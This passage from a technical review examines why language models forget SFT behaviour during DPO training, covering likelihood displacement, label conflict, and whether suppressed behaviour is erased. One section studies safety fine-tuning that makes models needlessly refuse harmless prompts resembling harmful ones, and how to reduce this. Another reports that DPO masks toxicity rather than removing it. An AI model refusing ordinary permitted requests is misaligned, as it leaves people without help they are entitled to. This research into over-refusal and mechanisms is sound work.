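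Luo and colleagues propose a form of sharpness-aware minimisation, which calculates each gradient at slightly shifted parameters to favour flatter regions of the loss. They shift only the output layer, which adds little computing time. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this made the chosen responses more likely than ordinary training did, slowed the fall in the likelihood of the rejected ones and stopped the most confident responses from becoming more likely. These results support the curvature account of squeezing. Luo and colleagues treat likelihood displacement as another name for the same effect, but their theory holds the hidden vectors fixed, so it leaves out the changes in those vectors that let "Yes" overtake "No".

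### Tokens that occur in both responses

A single preference pair can also train a model to make the same token both more and less likely, if the token appears in both the preferred and the rejected answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the Llama 3 models, describes a possible case involving formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer. When these tokens counted towards the DPO loss, models sometimes repeated text at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. The Llama team suspected that this conflict was the cause and removed the formatting tokens from the loss.

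A shared token can cause this trouble only if it comes after the point where the two responses differ. For example, a preference pair might contain "Yes, for about a month" and "Yes, for about a year". The opening words follow identical text, so their probabilities are the same in both responses and cancel from the margin. The end marker follows "month" in one response and "year" in the other, so DPO raises its probability in one context and lowers it in the other. These contexts are almost the same to the model, so each update can also change the end marker's probability in the other context. Answers would run on if the decrease carried over too strongly, and stop early if the increase did.

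*TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on training dialogues for autism therapy, extends the idea from formatting to ordinary words. It builds pairs that differ in only a few important tokens and weights the shared and differing tokens separately in the loss.

The Llama team also added a term that rewards the chosen response's own log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - 0.2\,\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

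If the added term uses the log-probability of the whole response, it rises by 0.40 when the chosen response's log-probability falls from −10 to −12. The DPO loss falls by only 0.22 in the opening example, so the total loss now increases, which discourages that change. The added term also remains effective late in training. *3D-Properties* (2024) shows that the ordinary DPO gradient on the chosen response vanishes as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whereas the added term's gradient does not.

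The added term raises the probability of the chosen responses in the preference data, which may not resemble the SFT targets. This helps to preserve the earlier behaviour if the two datasets agree, but if they conflict, it makes answers that contradict the SFT data more likely. Joint training differs because its SFT loss uses the original SFT examples.

### The starting point for DPO

All of these effects depend on the model that SFT produces. Feng and colleagues argue that weak SFT leaves both responses unlikely, and that DPO then quickly lowers the probability of the rejected response but barely raises that of the chosen one. Their argument is theoretical, and the plot behind it leaves out the reference model. It overlaps with the squeezing account in predicting trouble when the rejected response is already unlikely.

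More SFT is not a simple cure. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one or ten passes of SFT on the chosen responses. The longer SFT had lasted, the faster all the tracked responses fell once DPO began. Their explanation is that SFT concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers, which tightens the squeeze. (They found that also training on the rejected responses during SFT weakens the effect.)

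The preference data's coverage also matters, because DPO gets no direct information about answers outside the preference pairs, even if the SFT model favours them. Kim and colleagues recommend including more high-quality responses in the pairs and running DPO in rounds, using the newest model as the reference and to help generate the next set of pairs.

### Telling these effects from label conflict

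A developer who measures only the SFT loss before and after DPO can't tell label conflict from the effects described here, because any of them can raise that loss. Searching for rejected responses that resemble SFT targets can also mislead. In the refusal experiment, many rejected responses were refusals, but so were the chosen responses to the same prompts.

Kim and colleagues' analysis of a single DPO step can be used to isolate the direct effect of the labels. If we ignore the influence of other answers, a step raises an answer's probability when the answer wins more of its comparisons than the model currently predicts, and lowers it when the answer wins fewer. The model always predicts 50% at the start of DPO, so the labels directly push down the probability of an SFT target that loses most of its comparisons. If the target never appears in a comparison, its probability can fall only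 because of its similarity to other answers.

Kim and colleagues found that one training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Most other answers barely changed, though one similar in meaning to the chosen response also became more likely. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarity between pairs. Razin and colleagues add that displacement gets worse when one prompt's chosen response is another prompt's rejected response, so contradictory labels and displacement can reinforce each other.

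The most useful check is to track the log-probabilities of the chosen response, the rejected response and the SFT target separately during DPO, and to read samples of the model's outputs. The table shows the patterns to expect when one cause dominates.

| Main cause | Chosen response | SFT target | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label conflict | Usually rises | Falls | Answers that follow the preference rule |
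| Displacement by similarity | Falls | Falls if it resembles the pair | Answers unlike both responses, some of them opposite in meaning |
| Squeezing | Falls | Rises if it was already the favourite, otherwise falls | More uniform or repetitive answers |

The samples should include prompts unlike those in the preference data. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of DPO that raises the probability of chosen responses from the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The lowering part had no clear influence on the model's answers to prompts like those in training, but late in training it did influence answers to unfamiliar prompts. According to the paper, this may be one reason DPO generalises better than SFT. The same influence could also damage behaviour that the preference data never covers.

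The patterns overlap when a pair has both a conflict and similar responses, so changing only the labels is still the more reliable test. Reversing the labels should strengthen the SFT behaviour if a conflict is responsible, but the behaviour should decline either way if similarity is responsible. Razin and colleagues came close to this test when they replaced the reward model's choices between two responses of the same type with random ones. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts with either set of labels, so the decline didn't depend on which of two refusals the labels favoured.

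## What have experiments found about label conflict as a cause of forgetting?

No published experiment seems to have isolated label conflict by running DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed and measuring behaviour unrelated to the labels. Researchers have instead varied related factors, such as the goal of the second training stage or which tokens count towards the loss.

### Training on two goals in turn

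Bhandari and colleagues applied the two-stage procedure they used on HH-RLHF to three other pairs of goals: verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, helpfulness and harmlessness from PKU-SafeRLHF, and instruction-following and honesty from UltraFeedback. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all four pairs of goals in both orders, making eight runs. Each stage was a single pass of DPO over roughly 1,900 to 9,000 preference pairs.

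The table shows the reward margin and relative accuracy on the first goal's test pairs before and after the second stage. The last column shows the accuracy on the same pairs when the model had trained only on the second goal, taken from the run in the opposite order. An accuracy of 50% means no change from the original model.

| Dataset | First goal, then second | Margin | Accuracy | Accuracy after second goal alone |
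|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% | 38.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% | 41.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% | 45.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% | 51.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% | 51.4% |
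| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% | 84.3% |

On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training removed 69% of the helpfulness margin, while helpfulness training removed 24% of the harmlessness margin. On UltraFeedback, training on the second goal also improved the first, whichever goal came first. In one PKU-SafeRLHF run, the average helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by almost 10 points, which can happen when some pairs gain a great deal and many others lose a little.

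Accuracy on the first goal held up only in runs where training on the second goal alone raised that accuracy far above 50%. In the two runs where training on the second goal alone had almost no effect, accuracy on the first goal fell by 9.0 and 9.9 points, about as much as the 10.7 points lost in the run where the goals were most opposed. Forgetting therefore doesn't seem to require opposed goals, though some pairs could still conflict even when the average effect is neutral. There were also only eight runs, all with the same random seed.

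The design doesn't isolate the effect of label conflict, because the four datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and size, and in how clearly the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones. None of them contained exact flipped labels. The experiment therefore shows that a model can forget without flipped labels, but not how much more it would forget with them.

When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training, per-token margins rose for 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs. The second stage had its largest effects on the quarter of pairs with the highest margins after the first stage, where the model's preferences were already strongest. It lowered those margins on average in the helpfulness data but raised them on UltraFeedback.

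### Gradients almost at right angles

If two datasets directly conflict, a training step that lowers the loss on one should raise the loss on the other. Their gradients would point in roughly opposite directions. The usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction.

During the second stage, Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradient of the current goal with that of the previous goal on a fixed batch of pairs. The average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight runs, so the gradients were almost at right angles.

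This is evidence against direct opposition between the gradients as the cause. If the two gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.007, a small step that lowers the new loss raises the old loss by only 0.7% as much. But in the HH-RLHF run with that cosine, the helpfulness margin fell by 0.503, about half as much as the harmlessness margin rose (0.971). Bhandari and colleagues think gradual drift, differences in signal strength or the lack of further training on the first goal are more likely causes, but they call their evidence suggestive.

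The UltraFeedback runs raise doubts about the cosine measurement. Honesty training nearly doubled the instruction-following margin, so the two gradients should have been broadly aligned, but their cosine was only +0.004, and −0.001 in the opposite order. If the measurement failed to detect such a strong benefit, it could also fail to detect opposing gradients, possibly because each gradient comes from a small batch, in which the peculiarities of a few pairs may hide what the two datasets have in common.

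The gradients also covered only the LoRA parameters, about 1% of the model's total. Both stages used DPO, so the results may not carry over to a model first trained on example answers.

A second diagnostic adds little evidence about whether label conflict causes forgetting. Bhandari and colleagues treated all the LoRA parameters as one long vector and found that the second stage moved it at right angles to its position after the first stage. But the vector's length after the first stage was between 48.8 and 49.4 in every run, although that stage ranged from 58 to 875 steps. LoRA normally starts many of its parameters at random values. With the usual defaults, those values alone would give a vector with this many parameters a length of about 48.9. The diagnostic therefore mostly compared the second stage's changes with random numbers, so one would expect a right angle whether or not the labels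 conflicted.

### Forgetting when every label is correct

A model can also forget when the rule for a correct answer stays the same across tasks. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* for a simple classifier that answers each prompt with one token. Several tokens can express the same answer, such as "Yes" and "Yep". The same prompt feature determines the right answer in every task, but the tasks differ in their other prompt features and in which wording the teacher (the source of the SFT answers) tends to use.

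The classifier has a list of weights for each token, one weight per prompt feature, and outputs the token with the highest score. Suppose it has learned an earlier task perfectly and has no preference between wordings. It then trains on prompts about cooking, with a teacher who always writes "Yes" for yes but uses "No" and "Nope" equally often. To match the teacher, SFT has to favour "Yes" over "Yep". Since most of the prompts are about cooking, some of that preference ends up in the cooking weight, although cooking has nothing to do with the right answer. The average change in the first step is

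$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho(a) - \frac{1}{M}\right)\mu.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\rho(a)$ is how often the teacher uses token $a$ when that answer is right, $M$ is the number of wordings for each answer, and $\mu$ is the task's average on the irrelevant features. If $M = 2$ and the average on the cooking feature is 3, the cooking weight of "Yes" rises by $0.75\eta$ and that of "Yep" falls by $0.75\eta$. The weights of "No" and "Nope" don't change. A prompt about cooking now raises the score of "Yes", even though cooking is irrelevant to the answer, so the classifier answers "Yes" to some borderline prompts where the right answer is no. It makes the same mistake on earlier prompts that mention cooking.

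The proof requires that the new task's prompts have a nonzero average on the irrelevant features and that the teacher's preference for one wording is stronger for one answer than for the other. It guarantees errors after SFT only for short training runs. Under the same conditions, reinforcement learning that rewards any correct wording equally makes no errors.

Liang and colleagues hold the rule for correctness fixed and vary the wording and the prompts. The initial classifier has no preferred wording for the teacher to contradict, so the forgetting occurs without label conflict. The theorem and accompanying simulations cover SFT on a linear classifier, not DPO or a language model, but preference pairs that favour one correct wording over another could plausibly have a similar effect.

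### Confident conflicts

If conflicting labels cause forgetting, removing them from training should reduce it. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* for conflicts between SFT targets and what the model already predicts. They look for these conflicts token by token, using entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In a confident conflict, both the entropy and the target token's probability are low, which means the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and the SFT answer has a different one.

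Suppose the model gives "ball" a probability of 99% and the SFT target 1%. In another context, it gives the target and 99 other tokens 1% each. The SFT loss on the target is 4.6 in both contexts, but the entropy is 0.06 in the first and 4.6 in the second, so only the first is a confident conflict. The gradient on the token scores is about 40% larger in the first context, and half of its squared length comes from the component that lowers the score of "ball".

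In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues ignored the loss on tokens that fell in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability. This almost eliminated forgetting on their general benchmarks, and they concluded that confident conflicts are the main cause of forgetting.

Their method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), keeps every token but multiplies its loss by the entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the example, the conflict with "ball" would get a weight of about 0.02, and the target in the uncertain context would get about 1. They fine-tuned three models on 19,000 maths problems with correct solutions written by a larger model. The general scores below are averages over tests of knowledge, instruction-following and Chinese pronoun resolution.

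| Model | Maths before | Maths, SFT | Maths, EAFT | General before | General, SFT | General, EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |

Models trained with EAFT learned nearly as much maths as those trained with ordinary SFT and forgot less. For the smallest model, though, most of the forgetting under SFT was on the Chinese pronoun test, where the score fell from 85.2 to 74.5.

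DFT, a competing method, gives a lower weight to every unlikely target, whether or not the model is confident in something else. Models trained with DFT lost 3.0, 4.1 and 8.4 points on the general tests. Each lost more than it did with EAFT and also learned less maths. This supports the idea that confident disagreement with the target matters more than low probability alone.

The masking evidence is harder to interpret. In a later test, Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, regardless of the target's probability. This also prevented forgetting, but the average maths score was 65.6. The test appears to have used Qwen3-4B, because EAFT's score in the same comparison, 69.27, matches its result for that model. Qwen3-4B scored 68.3 before any training, so masking seems to have stopped it from learning the task, and a model that learns less has less opportunity to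 forget. A fairer test would include a run that masks other tokens contributing the same amount to the gradient, but the paper includes no such run.

Many confident conflicts may not involve beliefs. Diao and colleagues found that the tokens that met the definition were mostly specific names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms and noise in the data. A model that predicts one name in a maths problem and is trained on another doesn't have to lose any general knowledge.

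This experiment supports the label-conflict hypothesis only by analogy, because it uses SFT data that conflicts with the model's prior beliefs and involves no preference labels or DPO. At the start of DPO training, a pair that contradicts a confident SFT model gets no extra weight, but unlikely tokens within the chosen response can still produce large gradients, as they do in SFT.

EAFT would also be unsuitable when developers want later data to override earlier data. Diao and colleagues advise against using it to correct outdated facts, because it would protect the model's existing answers, and warn that it preserves mistakes the model is confident about.

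### Comparing SFT with DPO

Thede and colleagues found much less forgetting on average under DPO than under SFT, whereas one would expect DPO to do considerable damage if conflicting preference labels were a major cause of forgetting in practice. However, their main experiment also used different data and learning rates for the two methods. SFT used 60,000 examples, half of them about law or medicine, and a learning rate five times as high as DPO's. DPO used 126,000 examples, 40% of them from those fields.

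A controlled comparison used the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and effective batch size for both methods. Matching these changed DPO's average loss by only about 0.3 percentage points, so the amount of data and the size of the training steps aren't the main cause of the gap between the two methods.

The losses varied across abilities and models. In the legal experiments, SFT reduced the verbosity of answers by 39.3% for Gemma models and 35.8% for Llama models, but by only 3.4% for Qwen models. DPO reduced it by at most 6.7%. SFT also made Gemma models 54.9% less likely to respond to requests that lacked some necessary detail. Multilingual performance fell by up to 29.4% under SFT and by about 9% under DPO. DPO left factual knowledge largely intact, but Llama models became 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

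The same SFT data had very different effects on models with different earlier training. The new answers may have contradicted what Gemma and Llama had learned about length more than they contradicted Qwen's training. But the model families also differ in architecture and pretraining data, and Thede and colleagues didn't compare the old labels with the new ones.

Running DPO after SFT reversed some of SFT's changes. Compared with the original Llama models, the share of relevant points covered in an answer was 14.1% lower after SFT but 4.8% higher after DPO. Instruction-following was 13.5% lower after SFT and 1.7% lower after DPO. Thede and colleagues call this partial recovery because they compare every result with the original model. A developer who had used SFT to teach narrower answers would see the increase in coverage as forgetting.

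The reference model may explain part of the recovery. Thede and colleagues report using the original model as the reference for DPO. If they also did so when DPO followed SFT, the DPO penalty would have pulled the model back towards its original behaviour, whichever response the labels favoured. Usually the SFT model is the reference, so the penalty pulls towards the SFT model's behaviour instead.

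SFT and DPO receive different information even when the amount of data and the subjects are matched. Thede and colleagues call algorithm and data "inherently entangled" because an SFT example specifies the whole behaviour to copy, while a preference pair gives only a relative judgement and leaves more of the reference model in place. Their DPO settings also include an RPO weight of 0.2, which normally adds an SFT loss on the chosen response. That would make displacement less likely than under plain DPO.

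They also replaced the legal data with the same amount of general-purpose data from Tulu 3, an open post-training collection. This helped some abilities and harmed others, with no consistent benefit, so the specialised subject matter doesn't explain the forgetting. None of these comparisons varied whether the preference labels agreed with the SFT targets. The results therefore show only that DPO can be fairly conservative with one set of preference data.

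### Forgetting in released models

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to individual questions before and after a training stage, across almost 30 combinations of model and training and 12 public benchmarks. They counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before the stage and incorrectly afterwards, and counted the reverse as backward transfer.

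Some of these changes are just luck, because the benchmarks are multiple-choice. If a question has $k$ options and a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, it makes one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong ones. Harmon and colleagues use this to subtract the expected number of accidental changes. Their corrected measure of forgetting is

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right),$$

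where $F$ is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong and $\bar a$ is the average accuracy before or after training.

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 15% of answers going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Chance alone would be expected to change 2% in each direction, so the corrected figures are 13% forgotten and 3% gained. Comparing average accuracy would show only the 10-point fall. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, but models often partly know an answer. These models also sampled their answers with some randomness, so a few answers would have changed even without further training.

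Most training stages produced low to moderate forgetting. Instruction tuning caused more forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge than on other questions, but it also improved maths, and larger models tended to forget less. Training instruction-tuned models on small sets of worked reasoning caused little forgetting or improvement. With large sets, the results varied widely, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained them. Models trained narrowly on programming problems forgot a lot, while the OpenThinker models, which were trained on broader data, forgot less.

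Some of the highest forgetting figures were partly due to the format of the answers. When the options were numbers, some models gave the number instead of the letter the test required. Others put their answer inside Python code. These models had learned from their training data to answer in a way that conflicted with the benchmark's instructions, and the scoring counted this as forgotten knowledge.

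Harmon and colleagues conclude that training in stages doesn't automatically erode what a model learned in pretraining. They also class as low the loss of about 2% on MMLU that Fernando and colleagues attribute to running SFT and DPO in sequence. But they studied released models that differed in data, training method and starting point, and they didn't change any labels. Their results give an idea of how much forgetting there is to explain, but can't show how much of it comes from label conflict.

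### Preference labels that contradict a learned stance

The published experiment closest to reversing a labelling rule after SFT is about the opinions models express. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o classify each one as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

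They first fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on one of two SFT datasets. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, barely changed that model's neutral share but raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. These changes happened early in training.

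DPO on UltraFeedback had less effect, reducing the neutral share by 10 to 13 points on abortion, immigration and climate change. On immigration, opposition rose by 10 points and support by 2. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the chosen and rejected responses expressing nearly the same mix of stances. A preference dataset can't directly teach a new rule about a trait if the two responses in each pair rarely differ on it. Comparing only the SFT answers with the chosen responses could therefore reveal a difference in stance that DPO would do little to teach.

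The researchers then built a synthetic preference dataset in which they controlled the stance of the chosen responses. DPO strengthened the model's SFT stance when the chosen responses shared it, but moved the model only part of the way towards the new stance when they disagreed. Under PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model largely kept its SFT stance. The effect of a label conflict depends on the training method as well as the data.

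This experiment varies label conflict more directly than the others do, and it shows that contradictory labels can weaken the behaviour they contradict, but that was their purpose. It measures changes in expressed opinions, so it doesn't show whether contradictory labels about immigration would also make a model worse at unrelated tasks, such as maths or following instructions.

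## Is the earlier behaviour erased, or does the model no longer apply the rule that produced it?

When DPO weakens a behaviour learned during SFT, the model may have lost the ability to give the old answers, or it may still be able to give them but no longer do so. Both cases can produce the same benchmark score, but they need different fixes.

### Inferring which rule applies

A model that has learned several rules has to work out from each prompt which one to follow. One can write this as

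$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_r P_\theta(r \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, r),$$

where $P_\theta(r \mid x)$ is the weight the model gives to rule $r$ when it sees prompt $x$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, r)$ is how it answers under that rule. Later training could change the weights and leave the rules themselves intact. (This is an idealisation, since a real model has no separate list of rules.)

Suppose that after SFT, the odds that the model applies the brief rule rather than the warm one to the question about rice are 9 to 1, and that DPO changes them to 1 to 19. The brief answer then appears 5% of the time. If the user adds "in one short sentence" and this multiplies the odds by 100, they become 100 to 19, and the brief answer appears 84% of the time. If DPO had destroyed the brief rule, no such cue would bring the brief answer back.

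In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan propose that the model no longer applies the earlier rule, and they found that a different prompt can restore abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) reports that fine-tuning quickly changes which topics and styles a model predicts, mainly at the start of a text, and that this takes little of the model's capacity, while factual knowledge changes much more slowly. A model could therefore start applying a different rule well before it loses any factual knowledge.

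### What DPO leaves in place

The classic evidence on DPO comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model, to avoid toxic text. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden vectors, to recognise toxic comments. They then looked for neurons that push the hidden vector in the probe's toxic direction. Each of these neurons adds a fixed vector to the hidden vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron activates.

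In Lee and colleagues' experiment, DPO lowered the average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic neurons' weights hardly changed, but the neurons activated less because small changes across earlier layers had shifted the hidden vector out of the region that triggers them. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic behaviour. When they multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the score rose back to 0.458, with no loss of general language quality.

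The reactivation is better evidence than the small change in the weights, because small changes can add up to a large effect. But the same edit would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too, so the close match between 0.458 and 0.453 doesn't prove that the edit reversed exactly what DPO had done.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) revised the earlier account of the mechanism. In four pretrained models, the researchers set only selected neurons to the activations they have after DPO. Changing the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241, while changing those 256 neurons lowered it only to 0.488. Changing all the neurons that had moved away from toxicity, about half the total, lowered it to 0.278. Yang and colleagues still think DPO leaves harmful abilities "thinly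 masked", but they think the masking is spread across the whole network.

Both papers applied DPO directly to pretrained models, so the behaviour that survived came from pretraining. Behaviour learned in a short SFT stage may be less robust.

DPO can also change a model's internal representations more than the word "bypass" suggests. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback and tested how well a linear probe could tell chosen from rejected responses. DPO made the two harder to separate in the Llama and Qwen models, although both then scored slightly higher on a conversation test. The models may still encode the difference in a form that a linear probe can't read. Sinha and colleagues link the drop in separability to a rotation of features that the original and trained models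 share.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) provides the strongest hint of lasting damage. Pollanen varied $\beta$ in DPO runs on three families of 7-billion-parameter models and found that exposure to a high $\beta$ caused losses of ability that persisted after he lowered $\beta$. This does not prove erasure, because training at a lower $\beta$ does not specifically push a model to use a suppressed ability again.

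### Suppression first, erasure later

Two studies from 2026 followed models long enough to see both processes. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into any of several equivalent pairs of symbols. They pretrained small models on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the expansions.

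The models quickly stopped producing the missing expansions, whose share of the output fell from about 50% to almost nothing. Yet when a missing expansion appeared earlier in a text, the models still predicted the continuation almost as well as possible. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

This happens because a consistent push and random noise move parameters at different speeds. With the optimiser the researchers used, $t$ steps in a constant direction move a parameter a distance proportional to $\eta t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, while $t$ steps in random directions move it only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for the push, which causes suppression, and $1/\eta^2$ for the noise, which causes erasure. If suppression takes 100 steps and erasure takes 10,000, halving the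 learning rate increases them to 200 and 40,000.

Luo and colleagues confirmed both relationships by varying the learning rate. When they also changed the loss to stop training against expansions that the model had already suppressed, the internal representations still decayed on the same schedule. Adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters could preserve the representations. DPO's reference model doesn't protect them, because it constrains only outputs on preference prompts.

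The same pattern appeared in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It almost stopped writing French after far fewer than 100 steps of English-only training. It recovered French at once if French text returned to the training data soon afterwards, but much more slowly if its internal representations of French had begun to decay.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that a small model partly recovered facts it had forgotten. They first taught it facts about two groups of invented people, drawing each group's answers (home towns, employers and so on) from a separate list. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, then partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new people, and later declined slowly.

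Early in fine-tuning, every new fact pushed the model towards the second list, shifting its hidden vectors for all people in the same direction. The shift hid the first group's facts without scrambling them. When the researchers subtracted the average change in the token scores for those facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, old facts recovered when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when a shared pattern helped to predict the new facts, as when a product's type helps to predict its maker. Even then, most of the old facts were still in the model. Removing the largest single component of the update to each weight matrix brought them back, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

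A preference rule such as "be warm" resembles the second case, since it favours nearly the same change on almost every pair. By analogy, DPO could suppress brief answers indefinitely without erasing the learned behaviour. But both studies used ordinary next-token training, and nobody seems to have tested whether removing the largest component of a DPO update brings the SFT behaviour back.

### How a rule spreads to similar prompts

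If a model infers which rule to apply, two different rules can coexist as long as it can distinguish their prompts. If it can't, it also applies the rule that was trained more strongly or more recently to the other rule's prompts.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare the harmful prompt "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" with a harmless one, "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The models learned to refuse harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful. The probability of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10% during training.

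To explain this, the researchers used the model's gradients to measure the similarity between prompts. This similarity is the $\mathcal{K}$ term in Ren and Sutherland's formula. Harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes were highly similar, and remained so throughout fine-tuning. The table shows the consequence, using invented similarities. It assumes that training on the harmful prompt raises the log-odds of refusing it by 6, and raises the log-odds of refusing any other prompt by 6 times that prompt's similarity to the harmful one.

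| Prompt | Similarity to the harmful prompt | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminating people | 1 | 2% | 88% |
| Eliminating jobs | 0.8 | 2% | 69% |
| Eliminating jobs, if the model separates the two better | 0.3 | 2% | 10% |
| How a hurricane forms | 0.1 | 2% | 3% |

The spread can also go the other way. Suppose the SFT data teaches the model to refuse the request about terminating people, and the preference data then favours a full answer to the request about eliminating jobs over a refusal. If DPO lowers the log-odds of refusing the second request by 5, then at a similarity of 0.8 it also lowers the log-odds of refusing the first by 4, and the refusal rate for the first falls from 88% to 12%. Both labels are correct and no prompt occurs in both datasets, so a check for contradictory labels would find nothing. Similarly, the reward model that Mu and colleagues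 trained on helpfulness comparisons wrongly applied the helpfulness rule to unsafe requests.

Lu and colleagues tried to separate harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes inside the model before teaching it to refuse. Their method, contrastive refinement, uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 lookalikes to train an intermediate layer to produce similar hidden vectors for prompts of the same kind and dissimilar ones for prompts of different kinds. They freeze the later layers during this stage, then apply ordinary safety fine-tuning.

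The table shows how often each model answered the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, and how often it responded safely to harmful prompts. "Extra examples" means ordinary safety fine-tuning with the harmless lookalikes added to the SFT data.

| Model | Answered, ordinary | Answered, extra examples | Answered, contrastive | Safe, ordinary | Safe, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
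| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

Contrastive refinement greatly reduced needless refusals with little or no loss of safety. Gains were smaller on CoCoNot, a similar test where models given ordinary training already answered about nine in ten prompts. The comparison with extra examples may be unfair, because models given those examples still answered only 74% to 84% of the lookalike prompts they had trained on. This suggests that 250 examples among more than 21,000 had too little influence.

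The separation stage also caused some forgetting. The Llama model scored 39% on OpenBookQA, a science test, compared with 45% after ordinary safety fine-tuning, and a judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinarily fine-tuned model only 46% of the time. Lu and colleagues expected some loss of knowledge, because nothing in the method explicitly preserves it.

The experiment used SFT for the refusals, so it doesn't show how well the separation would hold under DPO. Contrastive refinement also can't help when the two datasets contain the same prompt with opposite labels. In that case, the model can keep both rules only if something else in the input, such as an instruction at the start of the conversation, indicates which one applies.

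### What would count as erasure

A lower score, or even a complete absence of the old answers, isn't enough to show erasure. The behaviour should also fail to return when researchers reword the prompt, add examples to it or undo the main direction of the weight update. Each failed attempt to bring the behaviour back is only weak evidence of erasure, because another prompt or edit might have worked. A probe can mislead in the opposite direction, because it can find information that the model no longer uses.

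Relearning speed is a more decisive test if there is a suitable control. A developer could take the model after DPO and, as a control, a copy of the pretrained model that never had the SFT stage, and train both on a few SFT examples. If the DPO model recovers the old behaviour much faster, it had kept something from the earlier training. If both need the same number of examples, the earlier training has left no useful trace. This test works better for facts than for habits such as brevity, which the control might learn almost immediately.

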